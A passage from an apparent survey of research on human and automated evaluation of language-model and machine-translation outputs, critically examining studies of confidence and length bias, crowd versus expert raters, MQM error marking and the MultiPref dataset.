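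These figures are correlations, and answers labelled as more confident also tended to be labelled as more correct. The confidence labels are also not very reliable. Two of the researchers agreed 67% of the time on which of two answers was more confident (kappa 0.40). Changing the AI labeller could reverse a result. In another part of the study, one labeller rated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat less confident than the older GPT-4o (strength −0.12), while another rated it more confident (0.44).

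In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers and had a language model describe each difference in words. They then estimated each difference's effect on how often an answer wins, controlling for length, which can otherwise be mistaken for other qualities. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. On Reddit, definite and unqualified answers won 8 points more often. The HH-RLHF result combines hedging with dodging, though, and people can reasonably dislike an answer that dodges.

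The preference for definite answers also depends on the subject. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about controversial and value-laden topics, Movva and colleagues found that answers asserting a definite opinion won 8 points less often than neutral ones. Findeis and colleagues, however, found that PRISM's raters favoured confident statements much as Chatbot Arena's voters did. Both findings can be true because an answer can confidently describe the abortion debate without taking a side.

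Neither study repeats the test of whether tone hides errors. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, and Findeis and colleagues relied on an AI model to judge which answer was more correct. The two studies do make it plausible that people still like confident answers from models newer than those of 2023.

Reward models have a similar bias. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements above statements with added expressions of certainty, and gave hedged statements negative scores. This fits the crowd's quality scores, which caution lowered more than extra confidence raised. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models with answers known to be right or wrong. All of them scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged, and their accuracy fell by 22.6%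 on average when the correct answer was the hedged one. Training a language model against such a reward model would push it to drop its hedges, including those on wrong answers.

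## Length, completeness and planted errors in answers

An answer's tone has no bearing on whether it is right, but its length may matter. A longer answer may tell the reader more, but it also gives the model more chances to be wrong. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, for example, the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

To find out whether raters care more about length or accuracy, researchers have to vary the two separately. Wu and Aji (2023) did this in *Style Over Substance* by planting errors in answers of two lengths and asking two groups of people which answers were better.

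### Twelve versions of each answer

Wu and Aji used 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress. They left out mathematics, coding and creative writing so that anyone could judge the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered each question in six ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with about three minor errors, with about three major errors, with spelling mistakes and with bad grammar. It wrote each version at about 100 words and again at about 50, for a total of 12 kinds of answer. Wu and Aji then checked every answer by hand and edited those that lacked the requested errors.

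The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones could be obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Twelve kinds of answer make 66 pairings. With 40 questions and both orders of presentation, that gives 5,280 comparisons. The crowd raters, 377 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk (a website for small paid tasks), judged about 14 comparisons each. Wu and Aji accepted only workers with a 99% success rate over more than 5,000 tasks, and made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice.

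Experts cost more, so Wu and Aji had 20 of them judge a sample of 200 comparisons, spending about two minutes on each. An "expert" was someone with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, who didn't have to know the subject of the questions. The experts got the same instructions as the crowd. If they did better, the reason was probably general education, good English or more care.

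### From ratings to win rates

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each kind of answer starts at 1,000 points and takes points from its opponent when it wins, with more for beating a higher-rated opponent. A tie counts as half a win. These are the final ratings:

| Kind of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
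| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Bad grammar | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

The difference between two ratings predicts how often one kind of answer beats the other:

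P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with about 174 Elo points to one point of reward. It gives these win rates:

| Comparison | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer beats long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Long correct answer beats short correct answer | 67% | 68% |
| Long answer with major errors beats short correct answer | 58% | 31% |

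Experts and crowd raters liked length about equally when both answers were correct, but the experts penalized major errors far more heavily. The crowd so rated a long answer full of major errors above a short correct one, 1025 to 970, while the experts rated the short correct answer higher, 1029 to 892.

Doubling the length of a correct answer raised its score from the crowd by 121 points, while removing the major errors from a long answer raised its score by only 66. A language model trained against a reward model that accurately learned these ratings would gain nearly twice as much from the extra words as from the corrections. With the experts' ratings, it would gain about twice as much from the corrections as from the extra words.

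Careless clicking is at most part of the explanation. If many crowd raters had chosen at random, every win rate would have moved towards 50%, but they preferred long correct answers to short ones at almost the same rate as the experts. The crowd raters seem to have noticed the answers' length without checking much of their content.

The experts' figures are less certain than the crowd's because each expert rating rests on about 33 comparisons, while each crowd rating rests on 880. Chance could easily move an expert rating by 50 points. The experts' 270-point gap between long correct answers and long answers with major errors is too large to be explained by chance, but their preference for short correct answers over long wrong ones is less certain. The experts also made only about three comparisons for each of the 66 pairings, so the win rates for particular pairings depend heavily on how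 each kind of answer did against all the others.

On the 200 comparisons that both groups judged, the crowd and the experts agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.08). But only one expert judged each comparison, so the rate of agreement between experts is unknown, and some of the disagreement with the crowd may come from the experts' own inconsistency.

Wu and Aji's main finding is that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical, but this describes their experts poorly. The experts rated long answers with bad grammar (1108) well above long answers with several minor factual errors (1024). The crowd rated the two about the same. GPT-4, which Wu and Aji also used as a judge, showed the clearest preference for false answers over ungrammatical ones. It gave long answers with major errors 861 points and long answers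 with bad grammar 771.

### Asking only about accuracy

As a remedy, Wu and Aji proposed replacing the single verdict with separate ones. In another round, raters judged which answer was more accurate, which was more helpful and which was better written.

This did little to improve the crowd's judgements of accuracy. Among short answers, the crowd gave correct ones 963 points for accuracy and those with major errors 955, which means choosing the correct answer about 51% of the time. The experts gave the same two kinds of answer 1040 and 787, which means choosing the correct one 81% of the time. The crowd also rated long answers with about three minor errors (1036) as more accurate than short answers with none.

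Length influenced the experts' accuracy judgements too. Neither the long correct answers nor the short ones contained planted errors, and the form allowed ties, so raters should usually have called them equally accurate. Instead, the ratings imply that the long answer beat the short one on accuracy 69% of the time for the experts and 63% for the crowd. Some raters may have counted a missing detail as an inaccuracy. Their overall impressions probably also affected their accuracy scores, as happened when Hosking and colleagues' crowd raters marked extra factual errors in misplaced answers. In a split design, even expert accuracy scores could therefore introduce a preference for length that the developer meant to leave out.

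Wu and Aji titled one part of their paper "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" Their results are a good reason not to rely on this crowd to check facts, but a weaker reason to hire specialists, since the people who did better weren't specialists either. Careful general readers may be enough to catch errors as obvious as ten cups of coffee a day.

### Specialists explain their choices

Some errors take knowledge of the subject to spot. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 freelancers in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history. Each had at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in their field. Their qualifications could be lower than those of Wu and Aji's experts, but they were in the right subject.

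The 140 questions came from Reddit forums where people ask for simple explanations or put questions to historians. For 75 questions, the specialists compared an answer by GPT-3 with a popular human one. For the other 65, they compared two human answers, one of which had more upvotes. They chose the better answer, said whether the choice was hard and wrote a paragraph explaining it, which took 15 to 30 minutes per question. In fields with more than one specialist, all of them judged the same questions, which brought the total to 260 judgements.

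Specialists in the same field often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history, so only history met McHugh's minimum of 0.60. The other three fields had only one specialist each.

The written explanations show where some of this disagreement came from. One question asked how a loudspeaker can produce many frequencies at once, and one answer compared sound to colliding ocean waves. One physicist rejected it because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. Another preferred it because the picture made the idea easy to grasp. The second physicist may well have known the difference but thought it mattered less to a beginner. Separate scores for accuracy and clarity would have recorded both opinions, but someone would still have had to decide which mattered more.

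Xu and colleagues then compared the specialists' reasons with those of crowd raters who had judged answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web before answering. The crowd raters could consult the documents the system had found. The researchers took 50 explanations from each group, each for a choice between a human answer and a model's. They noted which qualities each explanation mentioned and marked the ones that decided the choice.

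The specialists mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowd raters 20 times. Completeness (whether an answer covers everything the question calls for) was decisive 12 times for the specialists and 6 times for the crowd raters. The crowd raters were much more likely to base their decision on conciseness or specific detail. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups, and they named it equally often.

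Xu and colleagues conclude that specialists judge substance while non-specialists concentrate on the surface. They may be right, but their comparison doesn't establish it, because the two groups saw different questions and answers by different models. The specialists were also instructed on their form to quote and explain any factual errors and to name any parts of the question that an answer had missed. Their explanations averaged 174 words and the crowd's 46, so they had more room to mention each issue. The gap in mentions of factuality is too large to be chance, but it could come from the form. The gap in mentions of completeness, 12 against 6, could easily be chance.

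Still, judging completeness probably takes knowledge of the subject. One question asked why men go bald on top but keep the hair at the sides. A specialist preferred an answer that named hormones and sun exposure over one that gave a single theory, but pointed out that both left out genetics. A reader who doesn't know that baldness is largely inherited can't notice that omission, though they could look up a false claim.

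### Do specialists prefer longer answers?

The two studies appear to contradict each other on length. Wu and Aji's crowd raters favoured longer answers, whereas Xu and colleagues write that the WebGPT raters preferred short, direct ones.

Much of the contradiction disappears if you look at what raters chose instead of the reasons they gave. Xu and colleagues also worked out how often the longer answer won:

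| Raters and comparison | Longer answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Specialists, 129 pairs | 68% |
| WebGPT crowd raters, 1,923 pairs of model answers | 57% |
| WebGPT crowd raters, 637 pairs of a human and a model answer | 52% |

The crowd raters often praised conciseness, but they didn't usually choose the shorter answer. The specialists chose the longer answer about two-thirds of the time.

Wu and Aji's ratings show the same pattern, although Wu and Aji describe their experts as the judges least biased towards length. Averaged over the six types of content, the long version was 93 points ahead of the short one for the crowd (an implied win rate of about 63%) and 154 points ahead for the experts (about 71%). The experts' gap was wider for every type of content except answers with major errors, where extra words didn't help much.

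The studies also gave raters different instructions. Wu and Aji's instructions named level of detail as something to consider, and a 50-word answer leaves out a lot. WebGPT's raters had to say how useful an answer would be to the person asking. The answers they saw averaged more than 110 words, and extra text meant more to check against the documents. People may want more detail when an answer is very short and care less once it covers the basics. Wu and Aji tested only two lengths, so they couldn't find the length at which that change happens.

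Specialists may like longer answers because longer answers have fewer gaps, or because specialists are as easily impressed by length as anyone else. *Judging the Judges* (2026) makes two comparisons that could separate these explanations, though it used them on AI judges instead of people. The first compares an answer with a version padded with filler, and the second compares a complete answer with a shortened one. A judge who only likes length will pick the longer text both times, while one who cares about content will pick the complete answer but won't reward the padding. Three AI judges leaned towards the padded version and a fourth leaned slightly against it, but all four usually recognised the complete answer. Running both comparisons with crowd raters and specialists would show which group is better at telling completeness from padding.

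In comparisons of answers to clinical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers were systematically longer, even when they were no better on the points that matter for safety. A developer who trained a model on those preferences could get longer medical advice that was no safer.

The other study, of legal work, raises a problem for the split design. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys judge documents for 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written each document at one of three intended levels of quality. When attorneys compared whole documents, they picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents against a list of specific criteria, the one meant to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time, and the scoring took more than twice as long.

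A document scored against a list of criteria gets no credit for a good point that the list's author didn't foresee. If that explains the result, asking experts only for attribute scores misses part of what they know. But the instructions that produced better documents may also have produced longer ones, in which case attorneys who only preferred length would have seemed to recognize quality. The result also applies only to these lists, and other criteria might have done better.

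### Near and deep expertise

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. They tested whether it matters if someone has specialist knowledge of a topic or only general knowledge of its field. For example, someone who has spent years designing databases knows more about a paper on them than most other computer scientists do.

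The five raters were four computer scientists and a mathematician with experience rating computer science material. Four had doctorates and one had a master's degree. In the "near-expert" part of the study, each computer scientist judged reports on five questions in or close to their own field. In the "deep-expert" part, each of the five raters wrote five questions on subjects they knew very well, ideally from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them.

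For each question, a rater read three reports, which took about 90 minutes in all. They ticked irrelevant passages, scored how well each report covered what they expected and checked whether the sources supported the main claims. Then they ranked the reports overall. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same qualities, and the researchers measured how often its verdicts on pairs of reports matched the raters':

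| What the raters and the AI judged | Agreement, near experts | Agreement, deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (raters' ranking against the AI's average score) | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether sources support the claims | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge resembles a near expert more than a deep one. The table is weak evidence for this because it covers 60 pairs for the near experts and 75 for the deep experts, so each of these differences could be due to chance. The AI also agreed more often with the deep experts on relevance. Agreement with an AI judge doesn't show that a rater is right.

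A follow-up gives better evidence that depth of expertise matters. The researchers showed raters 151 places in 20 reports where the raters had disagreed with the AI about relevance, along with the AI's reasoning where it was available. Raters could keep their own verdict, switch to the AI's or call the difference subjective. Near and deep experts kept their own verdicts at similar rates (15% to 17%). But near experts switched to the AI's verdict more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective, and this contrast was statistically significant.

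The near experts may have been right to switch, since an explanation can fill a gap in someone's knowledge. But they would also be easier to mislead with a plausible explanation that was wrong. A company that shows its raters an AI's reasoning to save time should check how often they accept bad reasoning, especially at the edge of their field.

Overall rankings were a poor indicator of completeness or padding. In a larger set of 600 comparisons on randomly assigned questions, the AI's coverage scores matched the raters' overall rankings 47.3% of the time, and its relevance scores matched them 34.5% of the time. Irrelevant paragraphs may have done little to lower a report's ranking. However, the AI and the raters often disagreed about which paragraphs were irrelevant, so the AI's scores are an unreliable measure of padding.

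Raters who knew the field still often disagreed with each other. On the same 600 comparisons, two raters gave the same verdict 55% of the time, counting a tie as a separate verdict. Agreement rose to 73% on comparisons between reports from a strong system and a weak one, so some of the disagreement came from close calls. The raters also had different priorities. One person's rankings followed their own scores for relevance and coverage, while another put much more weight on whether the sources supported the claims.

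The deep experts knew more than the near experts, but they had also written the questions. Much like end users, they knew what they wanted to find out. If the two groups judged relevance differently, either the deep experts' knowledge or their authorship could be the reason. A fairer test would give the same reports to two specialists with equally deep knowledge, only one of whom had written the question.

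## Professional translators marking errors, and crowd scores for the same translations

Translation is useful for comparing raters because different groups have scored the same translations, and anyone who reads both languages can check a translation against its source. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had six professional translators for each language pair mark the errors in the output of leading translation systems. These translators are the closest thing in language technology to a trained food panel. The study then compared the ranking of systems based on their work with rankings based on simpler scores, some from crowd raters.

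### Turning errors into a score

The marking scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), came out of EU research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. A translator reads a short segment of text beside its source, highlights each error, and gives it a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. A major error could mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but harmless. Translators can also mark something as neutral, which records a personal preference. Freitag and colleagues used these penalties:

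| Marked as | Points |
|---|---|
| Whole segment too garbled to mark | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

Translators mark at most five errors in a segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25.

For example, *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) quotes the sentence "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted", which a system translated into German with "cabbages" for collards and "lard" for chard. A translator might mark "lard" as a major error and "cabbages" as a minor one, for a total of 6 points. If a second translator marks both as major (10 points) and a third marks only "lard", also as major (5 points), the segment's score is the average, 7.

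Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. This statistical reason doesn't show that readers mind a major error five times as much as a minor one. The weight made little difference to the ranking, since counting only major errors gives almost the same order. It would matter more in training, where replacing one major error with four minor ones would lower a model's penalty.

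The translators had used MQM before, so they got a page of instructions instead of long training. The harshest of the six English–German translators gave an average of 2.45 points per segment, and the most lenient gave 1.69. But each translator scored all ten versions of every document they were assigned, so a translator's strictness applied to every system.

### Four rankings of the same systems

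The translations came from the 2020 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the field's main annual evaluation. Freitag and colleagues used 1,418 segments translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each English segment had seven machine translations and three human ones, and each Chinese segment had eight machine translations and two human ones.

Besides the MQM marks, there were three sets of simpler scores:

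- Six other professional translators per language pair scored each segment from 0 to 6. As with MQM, three of them judged each segment.
- Crowd raters used the same 0–6 scale, with one rating per segment. There were 276 for German and 70 for Chinese.
- WMT had already collected its own scores from 0 to 100. Its 115 raters for Chinese were crowd workers, who compared each translation with a human one instead of the Chinese original. Its 100 raters for German were researchers and translators.

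Ten systems make 45 pairs. Going by the published ranks, this is how often each set of scores put a pair in the same order as MQM, and where it placed the human translations:

| Scores | German: pairs in MQM order | German: human ranks | Chinese: pairs in MQM order | Chinese: human ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM | – | 1, 2, 3 | – | 1, 2 |
| Professionals, 0–6 | 44 of 45 | 1, 2, 3 | 44 of 45 | 1, 2 |
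| Crowd, 0–6 | 41 of 45 | 1, 2, 5 | 27 of 45 | 2, 7 |
| WMT, 0–100 | 29 of 45 | 1, 4, 10 | 18 of 36 | 9 |

(WMT scored only one of the two human translations from Chinese, which came last of nine.)

Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd raters underestimate human translations and rank translations substantially differently from professionals. The Chinese results fit this conclusion, since WMT's crowd agreed with the professionals on the order of 18 of 36 pairs, the number expected by chance.

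The German results fit it badly. WMT's researchers and translators produced the ranking furthest from MQM, while the crowd raters put most systems in the same order as the professionals using MQM, as has also happened with chat models. WMT's German ranking may be poor because WMT collected fewer than one rating for every two segments and scored different systems on different documents, which could favor systems given easier ones.

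Another problem with the crowd's German scores, which the ranks don't show, is that a bad translation scored almost as high as a good one. Crowd raters gave the best human translation 5.31 out of 6 and the worst machine translation 4.85, while the professionals gave the same two 5.16 and 3.32. The crowd may have missed errors in the machine translation or been reluctant to give low scores. Either way, a reward model trained on the crowd's scores would learn to score good and bad translations similarly.

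Linguists produced one of the German human translations by rewording an existing translation as heavily as they could while keeping its meaning. The professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked it fifth, and it came last in WMT's ranking. Freitag and colleagues think crowd raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. That may be true, but WMT's raters included translators.

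### Knowledge, marking scheme or context?

The MQM translators might have ranked the systems differently from the crowd because they knew more, because they had to mark errors, or because they could see the whole document. The study can distinguish between the first two explanations.

Crowd raters and professionals used the same 0–6 scale on the same display, so neither can explain why their scores differed. The professionals supplied three ratings per segment and the crowd only one, which makes the crowd's averages noisier. This noise could account for some of the disorder in the crowd's ranking of the Chinese machine systems, since the professionals scored all eight within 0.14 points of each other. It is less likely to explain the crowd's ranking of the human translations, because the professionals scored both at least 0.26 points above the best machine system, while the crowd put one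 of them seventh.

So the type of rater matters, at least for Chinese. But besides knowing two languages, the professional translators had experience judging translations, and they may have taken more care.

Professionals ranked the systems almost identically whether they gave a single score or marked errors with MQM. Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM separates similar systems better, and give the example of two Chinese systems that were 0.04 points apart on the 0–6 scale and 0.29 points apart in MQM. But the scales differ, and as a share of the distance between the best and worst of the ten translations, the gaps are 9% and 12%. MQM's clearer advantage is that developers can see what went wrong. For example, mistranslated words and phrases made up the largest share of the errors in both language pairs.

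The study can't show whether context affects ratings, because every group could see the surrounding document. Context may well matter, since a pronoun can look fine in one sentence but be wrong given the sentence before. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) treats the choice of raters and the use of context as separate questions, and predicts that raters will judge machines more harshly when they see full documents. To test that prediction, Freitag and colleagues would have needed a group of professionals who saw only isolated sentences.

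There are also no known correct scores to check the ratings against. Freitag and colleagues call MQM their "platinum standard", but the evidence that a single professional's scores are good is that they agree with other professionals' scores, and professionals may share tastes that ordinary readers don't.

### Automatic metrics against human raters

Automatic metrics are programs that score a translation, usually by comparing it with a human one. Freitag and colleagues found that most metrics agreed with MQM better than WMT's human scores did, and concluded that some metrics can outperform crowd workers. These are the shares of pairs in MQM order when only the machine systems count. The figure for metrics is converted from their average rank correlation, and the other two come from the published ranks:

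| Scores | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Average automatic metric | 82% | 72% |
| WMT raters | 67% | 64% |
| Crowd, 0–6 | 90% | 57% |

For Chinese, the average metric beat both crowds. For German, it beat the researchers and translators but lost to the crowd raters who used the 0–6 scale. These figures are all imprecise because they come from only 21 pairs for German and 28 for Chinese.

When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the systems being scored, the metrics' average correlation with MQM fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese. The metrics could rank machine systems reasonably well but often failed to score the human translations higher, even though they were better.

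*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair in the 2025 competition, but professional raters placed it considerably below the top systems.

### Can cheaper marking match the specialists?

MQM is expensive, and trained specialists can be hard to find for less common languages. WMT stopped using Mechanical Turk workers in 2023, but it has also looked for a simpler method than MQM. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a method in which raters highlight errors and mark them as major or minor, without choosing a category, then give the segment a score from 0 to 100. Bilingual speakers and translators can do this without MQM training.

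The researchers tried the simpler method on 13 English–German translations, 12 by machines and one by a person, and had experienced MQM specialists mark the same texts. Each method put 74 of the 78 pairs of translations in the same order as an earlier MQM evaluation. The simpler method took a median of 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM, and the MQM specialists cost twice as much per hour. The raters' overall scores also matched the earlier ranking better than a weighted count of the errors they had marked did. Like the attorneys in *JudgmentBench*, the raters may have noticed things that the count left out.

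Both groups missed errors. When the researchers replaced some phrases with random words, the specialists marked 76% of these and the other raters marked 56%. The earlier MQM evaluation had found 3.37 errors per segment, but the new specialists found only 0.53 with the same scheme. Two groups of professionals using the same scheme can therefore differ by more than the two schemes did.

Time may explain much of this. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had two new groups mark, without hurrying, English–Russian translations that WMT's annotators had already marked in 2024. One group was made up of in-house evaluators with strong English, who didn't need a degree or experience in translation. The other was 13 professional translators, who used a more detailed scheme with five severity levels.

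| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The in-house evaluators used nearly the same method as WMT's annotators but marked five times as many errors. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter more than the scheme. The comparison can't show whether skill or time caused the difference, and the professionals also used a different scheme. The extra marks aren't necessarily correct, though the professionals marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators found.

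All that extra work changed the order of the systems very little. On overall scores, WMT's annotators and the in-house evaluators each put 25 of 28 pairs in the same order as the professional translators. What the slower raters added was certainty. WMT's scores on this sample could separate the eight translations into only two statistically distinct groups, while the in-house evaluators' scores gave six and the professionals' seven. (Most of the authors work at Yandex, whose own system was among the eight and finished in the middle.)

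The professionals also scored accuracy and fluency separately. They put the human translation first for fluency but third for accuracy, behind two machine translations, so its overall rank depends on how much weight each score gets.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, found that professional translators rate translations faster when they see several at once. With three English–Japanese translations side by side, the average time per segment fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the typical disagreement between two raters fell from 20 points to 17 on the 100-point scale. The human translation also rose in the ranking, from fifth of ten when raters saw one translation at a time to third when they saw three or four. All the raters were professionals, so the study doesn't show whether the method would help amateurs.

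WMT now mostly has professionals mark errors with a simpler method than MQM, which it kept for only two language pairs in 2025. According to WMT (2026), the human scores from its 2026 competition were collected with the side-by-side method, and *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors in the released data, none with a category. Professionals' ratings of human translations have also changed since 2020. In the 2025 results, human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs.

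## The same comparisons labelled by crowd workers and by experts

Two groups of raters can rank language models identically while disagreeing about many individual answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) shows this with MultiPref, a 2024 dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers by six models. Two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. The dataset's makers assumed that people in the same group don't vary, and left this for others to test.

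Jha is an independent researcher, and the paper is a single-author preprint. The code will be public only once a venue accepts the paper, so other researchers can't yet check the analysis.

### How often the groups chose differently

Jha wanted one label per group for each pair: answer A, answer B or a tie. With only two people in a group, a disagreement leaves no majority, and the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. Whatever rule settles these splits therefore decides about half of the expert labels, and the results depend heavily on the rule:

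| How to label a group that splits | Groups' labels differ | Groups name opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| Prefer B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Prefer A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| Call every split a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Leave out pairs with a split | 23.6% | 9.2% |

Under the first rule, if one expert picks A and the other picks B, the experts' label is A.

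Jha's main figures are in the last row, which needs no such rule. It covers the 2,885 pairs (27.6%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these, or about 265 pairs. On another 14.4%, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

Jha treats these figures as a lower bound on disagreement, because pairs on which each group is unanimous are probably easier than the rest. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, for example, an expert disagreed with the crowd's majority on 11.7% of items, but on only 3.7% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The 2.5% in Jha's results is consistent with the lower bound, because it divides the same 265 disagreements by all 10,461 pairs. It counts every split within a group as a tie, so the groups can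 pick opposite winners only when both are unanimous.

But the minimum rate of disagreement between the groups doesn't set a minimum for the effect of expertise, because some of these reversals would happen even if experts and crowd workers judged in exactly the same way. Suppose everyone in both groups has an 80% chance of picking the better answer and never calls a tie. Two experts will both pick the better answer 64% of the time and both pick the worse one 4% of the time, and so will two crowd workers. Both groups will then be unanimous on 46% of the answer pairs, including 5% where they pick opposite winners. That 5% is 11% of the unanimous pairs, slightly more than Jha found.

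Jha reports how often the two experts disagreed with each other, but not how often they disagreed with crowd workers. Comparing the two rates would show how much of the disagreement between experts and crowd workers comes from the difference between the groups.

Jha's second dataset suggests that two groups can disagree this often even when neither is a crowd. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) hired 58 people to compare six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. They counted these people as experts because most were graduate students. The authors also judged some of the same answers. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the authors and the hired experts gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. These rates are close to those for MultiPref's experts and crowd workers.

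MultiPref's experts often disagreed, but they weren't necessarily careless. Some pairs may have been close calls, and experts can also differ on principle, as psychiatrists do about which answers are safe. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text classification, agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that language models disagreed about. Agreement between non-experts fell by a similar amount.

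### Why the rankings still matched

MultiPref's experts and crowd workers ranked the six models in the same order, agreeing on all 15 pairs, and so did the two groups in the second dataset. In MultiPref, the rankings matched under every rule in the table except the third, which changed the positions of four of the six models. Jha attributes that exception to the labels favouring B over A by 1.78 to 1.

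Crowd workers and experts can disagree on individual comparisons and still rank models the same way, because reversals in opposite directions cancel. Suppose experts prefer model X to model Y in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and crowd workers reverse 92 of the 1,000 labels. If 50 of those reversals go against X and 42 go in its favour, X's win rate falls only from 60% to 59.2%.

In MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd labels moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Part of that is chance, because if each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, hiring new people from the same group would typically move its win rate by about 1 point. The typical shift between experts and crowd workers was 1.9 points, so the two groups probably do differ somewhat.

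Such shifts are more likely to change a ranking when the models are close together. In MultiPref, the gaps between adjacent models, from the top of the ranking to the bottom, were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimates that the two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping places, but they did not.

A ranking of ten models would be much more likely to change. Jha estimates a 0.86 probability that at least one model would change place, and a short calculation gives the same figure. If ten models are evenly spaced over the same range of win rates, neighbours are 2.2 points apart. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so on a normal curve each pair of neighbours has a 0.199 chance of swapping. The chance that none of the nine pairs swaps is 0.801⁹, or 0.136, so the chance of at least one swap is 0.864. For 20 models, the estimate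 is 0.9997.

Jha checks the method on six models. Assuming the models are evenly spaced, the formula gives a 28% chance that the ranking changes, and when Jha repeatedly drew random samples from the real comparisons, the ranking also changed 28% of the time. This match is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the real models aren't evenly spaced. With their actual gaps, the formula gives about 61%. Jha also estimates that one pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. The ranking changes whenever any pair swaps, so its chance of changing must be at least 38%. The two 28% figures must therefore measure different things.

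So 0.86 is a rough estimate. It also assumes that the models' shifts are independent, and six models are too few to test this properly. But a ranking changes more easily when more models fall within the same range, and public leaderboards often have far more than ten models.

Jha argues that a stable ranking shouldn't reassure anyone who uses the labels individually, for example to train reward models, but the paper doesn't test this. A reward model fits its scores to many comparisons at once, so random reversals should partly cancel in training, much as they do in a ranking. Reversals that follow a pattern, such as those caused by a crowd's preference for confident answers, wouldn't cancel. Jha doesn't report what kinds of answer the two groups disagreed about, so it's hard to tell how much of the 9.2% would matter in training.

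### Which group automated judges resemble

Developers often replace human raters with a language model, and defend the choice by reporting how often it agrees with people. The figure depends on which people they mean. Jha had three open models judge 2,500 of the MultiPref comparisons, showing each pair in both orders:

| Automated judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
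| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

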